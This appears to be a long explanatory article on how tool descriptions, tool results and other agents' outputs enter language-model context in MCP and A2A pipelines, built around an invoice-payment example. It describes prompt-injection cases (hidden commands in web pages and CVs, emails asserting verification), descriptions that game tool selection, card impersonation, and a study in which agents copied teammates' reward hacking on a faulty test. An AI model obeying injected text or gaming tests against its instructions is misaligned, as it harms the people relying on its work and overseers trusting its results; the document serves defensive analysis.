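# Tool descriptions and other agents' outputs as inputs in composed agent pipelines, and whether contracts can specify the whole

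## What is a composed agent pipeline?

A composed agent pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents work on one task, each calling outside tools and passing its output to the next. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call a tool, such as a search engine or a payment service, read the result, and call another. The parts often come from different makers. A company might rent its language model from one firm, use a currency converter that a second firm operates, and buy one of its agents from a third.

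Two open standards support this kind of assembly. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to connect language models to tools, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 for communication between agents. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that under both protocols, models learn what a tool can do mainly from natural language. Much of what passes between the parts of an agent pipeline is prose that the receiving model interprets, whereas the parts of an ordinary program exchange values through fixed interfaces.

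### One sequence of text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence, and it builds a reply by doing this repeatedly. Its *context* is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. An agent's context usually contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own earlier output.

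All of this reaches the model as a single sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the model's computation as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is data from outside, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Once joined, *d* is input to the same function as *p*.

Web applications once had a similar-looking problem. They built commands in the database language SQL by pasting in a visitor's input, so a visitor could type something that the database then executed. Parameterised queries fixed this. The programmer writes the command first, and the database engine takes the visitor's input separately, as a value it can never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place for such a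 fix because they do not distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token from the text so far.

Developers label each stretch of text with role tags, which record whether it is the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output. Models are trained to give some roles more authority than others, and they should treat a tool's output as information, not as commands. This training has some effect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) hid fake user commands in web pages that agents had to summarise. Most of the models obeyed in 0 to 2% of runs, but the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26%.

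The same researchers also trained probes to measure what the tags do inside a model. Probes are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The training text was identical under every tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that marked them as the user's words. Style outweighed the tags in that last case, so a role tag is one piece of evidence for the model, which other evidence can override.

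*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The theorem does not give a failure rate for any particular model, and it does not rule out perfect prevention in an architecture that enforces a separation.

In the resulting failure, called *prompt injection*, a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user. The term dates from 2022. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. The candidate has no access to the system and only needs to write something that the system will later read.

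### One turn of the agent loop

The application that runs the model and decides what enters its context is the *host*. The model itself only produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a structured request, and other software carries the request out. One turn goes like this:

1. The host assembles the context. For each tool it includes a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types.
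2. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments.
3. The host runs the call, or forwards it to whoever operates the tool.
4. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. Suppose a user asks what 4,500 euros is in dollars. The model emits a call to a conversion tool with the amount and the two currencies. The host runs the tool and adds the string it returns, "4995.00", to the model's context, and the model writes a sentence with that figure. If the tool had also returned a paragraph of advice, the host would have added that to the context too.

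In step 1, the tool descriptions go into a privileged position. OpenAI's *Function calling* says the company's interface inserts them into the system message, and Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a system prompt that combines the tool definitions with the developer's instructions. A third party's description can therefore sit beside the text that is supposed to have the most authority.

In step 3, a host could ask a person for approval before running the call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP and found such a blocking approval step in 37.2% of them. Logging, which records a bad payment but does not prevent it, appeared in 90.8%.

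Because of step 4, text accumulates in the context. A sentence that arrives with the second tool result is still there when the ninth arrives, unless the host removes it.

### Tool servers and handoffs

A *tool server* is a program, often controlled by a third party, that offers tools to agents through a protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A host application can connect to many servers at once. MCP's *Architecture overview* describes a pattern in which the application collects the tools from every connected server into one registry for the model.

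Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Text from two servers can still end up in the same context, where a single model reads both.

In a *handoff*, one agent passes a task to another, along with some text or data. The first agent's output becomes part of the second agent's context. Much like a tool result, it is text that the receiving model did not write and usually cannot check.

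### Calling a library and reading a description

When a programmer uses a library, she reads its documentation and writes a call, and her code then determines which function runs and when. An MCP application differs because, by default, the model chooses which tools to call and when, as Majeed and colleagues observe.

Unlike most code comments, a tool description can also change how a pipeline behaves. A compiler ignores comments. According to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python language reference, Python's syntax ignores them too, except for a comment at the top of a file that declares its character encoding. A library's author could write "always call this function first" above a function, and every program that uses the library would run as before. But a model reads the equivalent sentence in a tool description each time the host puts it into the context, and may act on it.

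Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how strong this effect can be. They gave a model two tools with the same interface and changed only one description, running each test in both orders because models tend to favour whichever tool comes first. When they added a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be called whenever possible, both GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the other tool. Several edits together raised the ratio above eleven. A comparable edit to a comment in a library would have had no effect. These models are now old, and the exact ratios may not carry over to newer ones.

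Developers cannot simply leave out tool descriptions. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. Descriptions therefore serve as an interface, but with weaker checks. Software can reject a call whose arguments do not fit the schema, but MCP has no built-in check that a description matches the tool's code. Shi and colleagues compared 19,200 descriptions with their code, using a checker that relies on a language model, and found that 9.93% did not match. They illustrate the problem with a weather tool whose description does not mention that it stores the user's query and reports it to an analytics service. Such mismatches can be unintentional, because descriptions go out of date as code changes.

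### The invoice pipeline

Consider a company that pays its suppliers with three agents, all running in one host.

- The **reader** opens an emailed invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number. A document-software vendor built it. It can use the tools of a mail server.
- The **checker** compares those details with the purchase order, which the host takes from the company's own records. The company's staff built it. Orders are in dollars and some invoices are in euros, so it can use a third-party currency server.
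- The **payer** calls the payment tool, which a payment server offers. An accounting-software firm built it. The payment tool takes dollars, so the payer can use the currency server as well.

The company has three requirements for the whole. They concern the *trace*, the ordered record of the system's observable events, here mostly tool calls and results. Write pay(*i*, *a*, *m*) for a call that pays amount *m* to account *a* for invoice *i*. For every such call in the trace:

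- *a* is on the company's list of approved accounts;
- *m* is at most the amount on the purchase order for *i*;
- no other payment call in the trace is for *i*.

None of this mentions what any model was "thinking". A short program with access to the approved accounts and the purchase orders could read the trace and decide whether the system had complied. (A pipeline that never paid anyone would comply too, so the company also needs it to pay valid invoices. That is a separate requirement.)

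Text from one party enters another party's model at these points:

| Text | Who writes it | Which agent's model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the mail tools | Operator of the mail server | Reader |
| The invoice email, returned as a tool result | The supplier, or anyone else who can email the company | Reader |
| Extracted supplier, amount and account | Reader | Checker |
| Descriptions of the currency tools | Operator of the currency server | Checker and payer |
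| Converted amounts | Operator of the currency server | Checker and payer |
| Approval and payment details | Checker | Payer |
| Description of the payment tool, and its receipts | Operator of the payment server | Payer |

The division of labour is sensible. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The reader handles mail from strangers, so it has no payment tool. But the rule doesn't restrict what the reader writes. If the reader copies a sentence from the email into the supplier field, the checker's model reads it, and if the checker copies it too, the stranger's text reaches the payer, the only agent that can move money.

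An email can be fraudulent without being a prompt injection. An invoice with a fraudster's account number contains false data, but a reader that extracts the number faithfully has worked correctly. The checker should catch the fraud by comparing the number with the approved list. An email that tells the model to report the account as already verified is an injection, and it works only if some model treats that text as an instruction.

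The pipeline can also fail without an attacker. Suppose the purchase order allows $5,000 and the invoice is for €4,500. The checker looks up the exchange rate, gets 1.11, computes $4,995 and approves the invoice. An hour later the payer looks up the rate again, gets 1.12 and pays $5,040. Each agent did what its builder intended and the currency server returned the correct rate both times, but the company paid $40 more than the purchase order allowed. A specification requiring the checker to pass on a dollar amount and the payer to pay exactly that amount would have prevented the overpayment, but its author would have needed to consider both agents together.

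Engineers handle this kind of problem with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component will do provided that its surroundings behave in a certain way. It is far from settled whether this method carries over to agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents do, and found no system with formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. In one of the studies, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. That result comes from a single benchmark and two open-weight models, and the review gives it the lowest certainty rating, but it shows that checking actions one at a time can leave the task as a whole unsolved. For the invoice pipeline, the question is whether the vendor, the company's staff,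 the accounting firm and the server operators could each specify their own part, without seeing inside the others, so that the specifications together ensure that the company pays only approved accounts, at most the ordered amount, and once per invoice.

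## What does a tool server put in front of the model, and what does the protocol promise?

MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to that foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the existing maintainers would keep control of its technical direction.

The current specification is dated 28 July 2026. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year.

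The specification uses words in capital letters to show how binding a rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. A server that breaks a MUST rule does not conform to the specification, but it might still run, and hosts might still connect to it.

### Listing and calling a tool

For each server, the host runs a *client*, a component that handles the connection to that one server. The client for the currency server starts by sending a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool it offers, such as this one:

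```json
{
  "name": "convert",
  "title": "Currency converter",
  "description": "Convert an amount at the current exchange rate.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. EUR" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. USD" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
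  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "rate": { "type": "number" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["rate", "amount"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The two schemas are written in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the shape of data. A call to this tool must include a number and two strings, and its structured result must contain two numbers.

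The host puts the definition into the checker's context. When the checker's model asks to convert the €4,500 on an invoice, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "convert",
    "arguments": { "amount": 4500, "from": "EUR", "to": "USD" } } }
```

The server replies:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
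    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"rate\": 1.11, \"amount\": 4995}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "rate": 1.11, "amount": 4995 } } }
```

(A real request also has a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's capabilities.)

The reply contains the same answer twice, as text in `content` and as data in `structuredContent`. The `resultType` shows that the call has finished. A server that first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, returns `input_required` with a question. The client collects the user's answer and sends the call again.

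### What the model can read

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs the messages between clients and servers. Its architecture guide notes that the protocol does not cover what the host then does with those messages, so the specification alone does not determine what a model will see. But a host can put nearly everything a server sends into the model's context.

Some of that text arrives before any call. A tool definition contains a name, an optional display title, a description, parameter descriptions, and optional hints about the tool's behavior, called annotations. The descriptions are free text. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends a format only for names, which should be 1 to 128 characters long and contain only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots.

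A server can also supply *instructions*, which Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) defines as optional natural-language guidance for models that use the server. A client could put them in the system prompt, for example, according to the documentation of Model Context Protocol's C# library. They would then appear alongside the developer's own instructions, as the tool descriptions do.

The protocol recommends, but does not require, that tool names be distinct within one server, and names can repeat across servers. If the payment server also offers a tool called `convert`, the host has to tell the two apart, for instance by adding a prefix to each name. The prefix should not be the name each server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same name and the protocol does not verify these names.

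After a call, the server returns a result that can contain text, structured data, images and audio. The result can also contain a *resource*, which is a piece of data such as a file or a database record, or a *resource link*, which gives a resource's address, name and description. If the currency server returned a link to a table of the day's rates, the model could read the link's description, and could read the table itself if the client fetched it.

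Error messages are also text from the server, and they come in two kinds. A *protocol error* reports a problem with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Clients MAY show these to the model. A *tool execution error* is an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true. For example, the currency server might return "Unknown currency: EURO. Use a three-letter code." Clients SHOULD pass these errors to the model, because it can often correct the call and try again. The recommendation makes sense, but it also means that the model receives the server's advice on what to do next just when it needs to correct a call.

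The text and the structured data in a result need not agree. A tool that returns structured data SHOULD repeat it as text for older clients, but the output schema applies only to the structured part. The example code in the Model Context Protocol architecture guide adds only `content`, the part without a schema, to the conversation. A host built that way could validate the figure 4,995 and then show its model a sentence with a different figure. The two parts differ in one of the specification's own examples, where a tool returns two user records as data and a sentence beginning "Found 2 users" as text. That sentence is accurate, but validation would not have caught an error in it.

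### Which rules bind whom

Most of the strict rules about tool results apply to servers. If a server declares an output schema, it MUST return structured results that match it. Servers MUST also validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools, and sanitise outputs. The specification does not define "sanitise". A programmer can sanitise text for a web page by escaping the few characters that a browser would treat as code, but an instruction to a language model can be an ordinary English sentence with no special characters to escape.

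Most of the protocol's rules for clients are recommendations. Clients SHOULD validate structured results against the schema, check results before passing them to the model, show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, set time limits and keep a log. A person SHOULD also always be able to refuse a call, but Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in little more than a third of the applications they examined.

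A company that does not trust a server needs the stricter rule to bind the client, because rules that bind the currency server offer no protection if that server is dishonest or faulty. The company could rely on a check by its own client, but a client can skip that check and still conform. The Model Context Protocol proposal that widened the range of permitted schemas for the 2026 version had stronger wording, under which implementations MUST keep validating all inputs and outputs against their schemas. That proposal is now a historical record, and the current specification, which uses SHOULD for clients, takes precedence.

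The same proposal lets output schemas describe any JSON value. Previously they had to describe an object, so a server returning a list of rates had to wrap it in one. Input schemas can now express alternatives, such as "either a supplier's ID or a supplier's name". A schema could also require the rate to be positive, but it can't ensure that the rate is correct.

A few strict rules protect the client. A JSON Schema can refer to another schema at a web address. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), implementations MUST NOT fetch such addresses automatically, since a malicious tool definition could otherwise make the host send requests to machines inside the company's network. Clients MUST also treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

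### What the hints can and cannot do

Annotations can include four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol's maintainers reviewed them in a March 2026 blog post, which gives these meanings, defaults and possible uses:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation step |
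| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes can destroy something, not only add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can change or destroy things, do harm if called twice, and bring in outside content. But many servers ship without hints, and not all clients apply these defaults strictly.

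The hint about repeated calls matters because the company must pay each invoice only once. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client that loses its HTTP connection partway through a reply MUST send the call again as a new request with a new ID. If the payment server has already paid and its tool is not idempotent, the second request pays the invoice again. The server cannot recognise the repeat from the request ID, so it needs an argument that identifies the payment, such as the invoice number. An `idempotentHint` that wrongly marks the tool as idempotent would increase the risk of paying twice by encouraging the client to retry after other failures too.

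Participants in the original review disagreed about whether hints were useful. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even titles. The maintainers settled on a compromise that labels every annotation a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them.

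That compromise depends on clients distinguishing trusted servers from untrusted ones, and the maintainers report that most do not. Most clients trust any server that has been installed. Once the company had installed the currency server, such a client would accept its hints, and the rule about untrusted annotations would offer no protection.

Hints can still be useful when they come from a server that the company has good reason to trust. Their most common use is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. They can also be inputs to a *policy engine*, software that applies fixed rules to tool calls. A rule might block tools that reach outside parties once an agent has read private data. The maintainers argue that hints used this way need not be perfectly reliable if the engine also uses other evidence.

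The maintainers also say that hints do not help a model resist prompt injection, and that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. Even an accurate hint describes only one tool, while the risk depends on which tools an agent can use together. The maintainers cite the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In the invoice pipeline, the purchase orders are private, the emails are untrusted, and a payment sends both money and data to an outside party. The pipeline therefore has all three, though no single tool's hints would show this.

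The right label for the payment tool is also unclear. A payment adds an entry to a ledger and deletes nothing, so the tool's developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false. But the company might never get its money back, so it would probably prefer a warning.

The maintainers propose asking whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they argue, it is a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the authorisation layer or the runtime. A company that wants to be certain the currency server cannot send data elsewhere should restrict its network access. The July 2026 release makes it easier to block calls to a particular tool, because requests over HTTP now carry the tool's name in a header, which a gateway between client and server can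 check without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Contributors have made six proposals to change the annotations. A Model Context Protocol interest group is studying them, and also whether tool results should carry their own annotations. Annotating results would better suit cases like the mail server, where one email may come from a colleague and the next from a stranger.

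### Handles in place of sessions

Until July 2026, MCP had *sessions*. A server could give a client a session ID and store information under it, and the client sent the ID back with each later request. An online shop, for example, could keep a basket for each session, so a call to `add_item` did not need to specify the basket.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions because applications differed in what a session covered. ChatGPT created a new session for every tool call, so a shopping basket stored in the session would have disappeared before the next call could add a second item. Most desktop applications created one session at launch and used it for every conversation until the user quit. A server's developer could not know which behavior to expect. Few servers depended on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers,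 90.0% did not use the session ID in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application data under it.

A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a *handle*, an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The shop's `create_basket` tool might return `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model would then pass to `add_item`. The protocol has no special type for handles. They are ordinary strings, so the model has to infer from names and descriptions which string goes where.

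A handle could prevent the overpayment in the invoice pipeline, where the checker and the payer each looked up the exchange rate. Suppose the currency server offers a tool called `create_quote`, which fixes a rate for a limited time and returns an ID. The checker requests a quote, approves the invoice at $4,995 and gives the quote's ID to the payer. The payer passes the ID to the currency server, gets the same rate and pays the approved amount.

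This design makes the dependency between the two calls visible. In an August 2026 post, the Agentic AI Foundation describes the alternative, a server with a hidden "current environment" that one call sets and another relies on. If two calls set it at about the same time, the outcome depends on which came last, and a person reviewing either call cannot see the problem. With a handle, the quote's ID appears in the trace, and a short program can check that the payer used the quote the checker based its approval on.

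The drawback is that a language model now carries the ID. Alexander notes that the model may get the ID slightly wrong, or the host may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Alexander argues that current models already carry file paths, web addresses and similar identifiers reliably, but gives no error rate. A garbled ID is usually harmless, because the server will not recognise it and will return an error. A valid ID from the wrong invoice is worse, because it would pass the server's checks that the quote exists and that the company is allowed to use it.

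Expiry causes another problem. The specification advises servers to return a clear error when a handle has expired, so that the model can recover by creating a new one. That is reasonable for a shopping basket, but if the payer's model does the same with an expired quote, it will get a new quote at the current rate and make the overpayment that the handle was meant to prevent. The payer would need a rule, from outside MCP, that it must return the invoice to the checker when the quote has expired.

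Handles also appear in places where session IDs did not, such as chat logs and messages between agents. Alexander therefore recommends that a server check the caller's permission on every call and not treat having a handle as proof of permission. A server without user accounts can check only the handle, so its handles should be long, random and short-lived.

Removing sessions also made tool lists more uniform. A server's list MUST NOT vary between connections or change as a side effect of another request. Previously, calling one tool could make others appear. The list can still vary with the caller's permissions and change over time, even after the company's staff have reviewed it.

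### The protocol as a contract

Each row below describes one part of the exchange as a clause in a contract between the currency or payment server and the company's host. The last column lists questions that matter to the company but that no protocol rule settles.

| Part of the exchange | Server's side | Client's or host's side | Who checks | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | MUST list its tools, with valid schemas | MUST check that the schemas are valid | Client, for the schemas only | Whether the description matches the code |
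| Arguments of a call | MUST validate them | SHOULD show them to the user | Server, and the user if the host shows them | Whether €4,500 is the amount on the invoice |
| Structured result | MUST match the output schema, if it declared one | SHOULD validate it | Client, if it follows the recommendation | Whether 1.11 is the right rate, and for how long |
| Text result | MUST sanitise it; SHOULD repeat any structured data in it | SHOULD validate it before the model reads it | Client, by a test of its own devising | What counts as sanitised, and whether the text agrees with the data |
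| Behaviour hints | MAY supply them | MUST treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client, by deciding which servers to trust | What makes a server trustworthy, and whether a hint is true |
| Execution error | Reports it as text in a result | SHOULD pass it to the model | Nobody | Whether the advice in it is safe to follow |
| State handle | Returns it and, as advised, checks permission on each call | The model copies it into later calls | Server, for existence and permission | Whether it belongs to this invoice |
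| Approval of a call | None | SHOULD let a person refuse | The user | Which calls are sensitive |

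## What does one agent pass to another?

MCP governs what passes between a host and a tool server. When one agent hands work to another, the text it passes can range from a whole conversation to a single number, depending on how the developer connected them.

### Forms of handoff

The simplest way for the reader in the invoice pipeline to pass its work to the checker is to send the full conversation history. The checker's model then reads the original request, the reader's messages and tool calls, and the email itself.

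A summary of the work so far is shorter than the full conversation. The reader's model writes it, and the checker's model reads it instead of the conversation. The checker misses anything the summary leaves out, unless it can look up the original email.

The checker could also call the reader as a tool. It would send an argument, such as the ID of an email, and get back a final answer without seeing the steps that led to it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* explains that an agent that calls a specialist as a tool remains responsible for the reply, whereas a handoff gives the specialist control of the conversation. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction between delegating a sub-task and transferring a conversation.

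Agents can also communicate through a shared memory or file. The reader might add a line to a file for each invoice, and the checker might open the file an hour later. The checker's model would then read text from every agent that had written to it, including agents that handled other invoices.

Finally, an agent can send a task over a network to an agent that another organisation runs. Only the request, any follow-up messages and the result pass between them.

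### What one framework passes by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, passes the full conversation history to the next agent unless the developer changes the setting. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the library presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool. For example, the model can call `transfer_to_refund_agent` to have a refund agent take over.

In the invoice pipeline, that conversation would include the result of the mail tool, so the checker's model would receive the stranger's email word for word. If the checker handed over to the payer in the same way, the payer's model would receive it too. Although the reader has no payment tool, this default would pass strangers' mail to the agent that has one.

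A developer can prevent this with an input filter, a function that receives the history and returns what the next agent should see. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls from the history. It would remove the email but keep any message in which the reader's model had repeated part of the email.

The library also has an optional beta feature that collapses the earlier transcript into a single summary message with the assistant role. Text from the email could then reach the next model under the role that normally marks a model's own output.

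### The Agent2Agent protocol

If the document-software vendor moves the reader to its own servers, the company's host can no longer control the input to the reader's model, and the reader can no longer access the company's conversation. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises exchanges between agents hosted separately in this way.

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026). In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports broad support, but Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol.

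The protocol assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque, so the client does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. It defines four main objects:

- An *agent card* is a JSON document that describes an agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A *task* is a unit of work with an ID, a state and a history.
- A *message* is one turn in the exchange. It consists of parts, which can be text, files or structured data.
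- An *artifact* is an output of the task, and also consists of parts.

With the reader on the vendor's servers, one exchange might go like this:

1. The company's client fetches the reader's card, usually from a standard path on the vendor's server.
2. The client sends a message containing the invoice.
3. The reader's server creates a task. (For a simple request, it may just reply with a message.)
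4. The task's state changes from submitted to working. It may pause if the reader needs more input or an authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
5. The client receives the artifact.

The final response might look like this:

```json
{ "task": {
    "id": "task-7", "contextId": "invoice-1042",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [ {
      "artifactId": "a1", "name": "Invoice details",
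      "parts": [ {
        "data": { "supplier": "Brandt", "amount": 4500,
                  "currency": "EUR", "account": "3391" },
        "mediaType": "application/json" } ] } ] } }
```

The reader could also have returned these details as a paragraph of text. Even the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* does not strictly separate data from prose. In its example of structured data exchange, the client supplies a schema for a list of support tickets, and the agent returns the list as a string inside a text part.

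Each message has a role, which identifies its sender. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation of the project's Go library, lists only two roles, user and agent, besides "unspecified". A client sends its requests as the user, even if it is an agent. The receiver therefore cannot tell from the role whether a person typed the words, a model wrote them or a model copied them from an email.

Eon, a cloud data company, had a related problem when it moved three specialist agents out of its assistant's main process and connected them through A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, a member of Eon's team reports that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance (a record of where data came from and what was done to it) for a second person to check an answer. The team would still choose A2A.

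Requests for approval can also pass through several agents. An agent that needs a credential or a person's consent pauses its task and explains in a message what it needs. If its client is another agent, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request on. The person who decides may therefore be reading an explanation that several models have reworded. Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide that pausing a task does not itself grant permission.

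### What a card declares and what a signature proves

An agent's operator writes its card, so every statement in it is the operator's own claim. The vendor's card for the reader might contain the statements below. The last column gives ways the company could test them.

| Part of the card | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The vendor's name | Compare the signing key with one obtained from the vendor directly |
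| Address | A server at the vendor's domain | Check the server's security certificate |
| Capabilities | Supports streaming | Try the operation |
| Skill | "Returns verified payment details" | Test the reader on invoices with known answers |
| Version | 2.3.0 | None from outside, since the vendor could change the model and keep the number |

The skill descriptions matter most for delegation, because a client may use them to decide which agent gets a task. A skill is free text, such as a name, a description, tags and examples, with no formal meaning in the protocol. Ghumare points out that matching a task to an agent therefore still takes a model call or the developer's own routing table. If a model does the matching, the card's text enters its context, and hostile text in the card can influence the model much as poisoned tool metadata can.

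A vendor can digitally sign its card so that anyone with the vendor's public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The same data can be written in JSON in different ways, so the vendor first puts the card, without its signature field, into a standard form with a fixed order of fields and no unnecessary spaces. The vendor then signs the resulting string and adds the signature to the card. The client rebuilds the same string and checks the signature against it.

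A valid signature does not show who holds the key. The signature's header can include a web address from which to fetch the public key, and the signer chooses that address. An impostor could copy the vendor's card, replace the reader's address with its own, sign the result with its own key and link to that key. A client that fetched the key from that link would find the signature valid. To detect the impostor, the client must get the vendor's key from a source it already trusts, or have some other reason to connect the key with the vendor.

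The Linux Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", while Ghumare writes that signing secures a card's integrity but leaves identity unsolved. Both can be right, because a signature establishes identity only when the client already knows whose key it is.

Even if the signature was made with the vendor's genuine key, it proves only that the vendor declared the reader "returns verified payment details". It does not prove that the details are verified, and it does not cover the artifacts the reader later sends. Signed records that travel with each task would address a different part of the problem.

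The release candidate also makes signing optional. A card MAY carry a signature, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting the card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes signing and verification as separate features that developers must each turn on, so a vendor could sign every card without any of its customers checking the signatures.

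### Three losses without an attacker

A handoff can lose information that matters even if everyone is honest and every message arrives intact. Here are three ways this could happen in the invoice pipeline.

**A summary drops a caveat.** A supplier sends invoice 1042 with a note: "This replaces invoice 1041, which had the wrong date." The reader's summary gives the supplier, amount, account and new invoice number, but omits the note. The company has already paid invoice 1041. The checker finds that 1042 matches the purchase order and approves it, so the company pays twice for the same goods. A program that checked the trace for two payments with the same invoice number would find nothing wrong.

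**The reader passes on a guess as a fact.** Another invoice is for 4,500 but does not name a currency. The supplier has a German address, so the reader's model guesses euros. The output schema requires a currency and has no field for uncertainty, so the reader passes on `"currency": "EUR"`. The checker cannot distinguish this guess from a currency printed on the invoice. It converts the amount to $4,995, which is within the $5,000 order, and the payer pays it. The supplier meant dollars, so the company overpays by $495.

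**An agent can mistake an outsider's text for another agent's.** A supplier writes, "Your purchasing team has already checked this against the order." This was true last week, but the company has since reduced the order to $4,000. The reader copies the claim into its notes without the supplier's name. The checker treats it as the reader's own finding and skips the comparison, so the company pays $4,995 instead of $4,000.

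Better handoffs would prevent all three errors. The reader could pass on a link to the original email, mark which values it inferred and attribute each statement to its source. The checker could also compare every invoice with the current purchase order, regardless of the notes.

### How agents respond to a colleague's work

Text that one agent passes to another can change the receiving agent's behaviour even when it contains no instruction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy a teammate's reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, each a single model session that submitted work.

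Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. An agent could submit honest code and fail, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In team conditions, agents could open a file showing code that teammates had submitted. An automatic label marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The main results for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, come from several experiments:

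| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, when working alone | 7% |
| Only honest submissions | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
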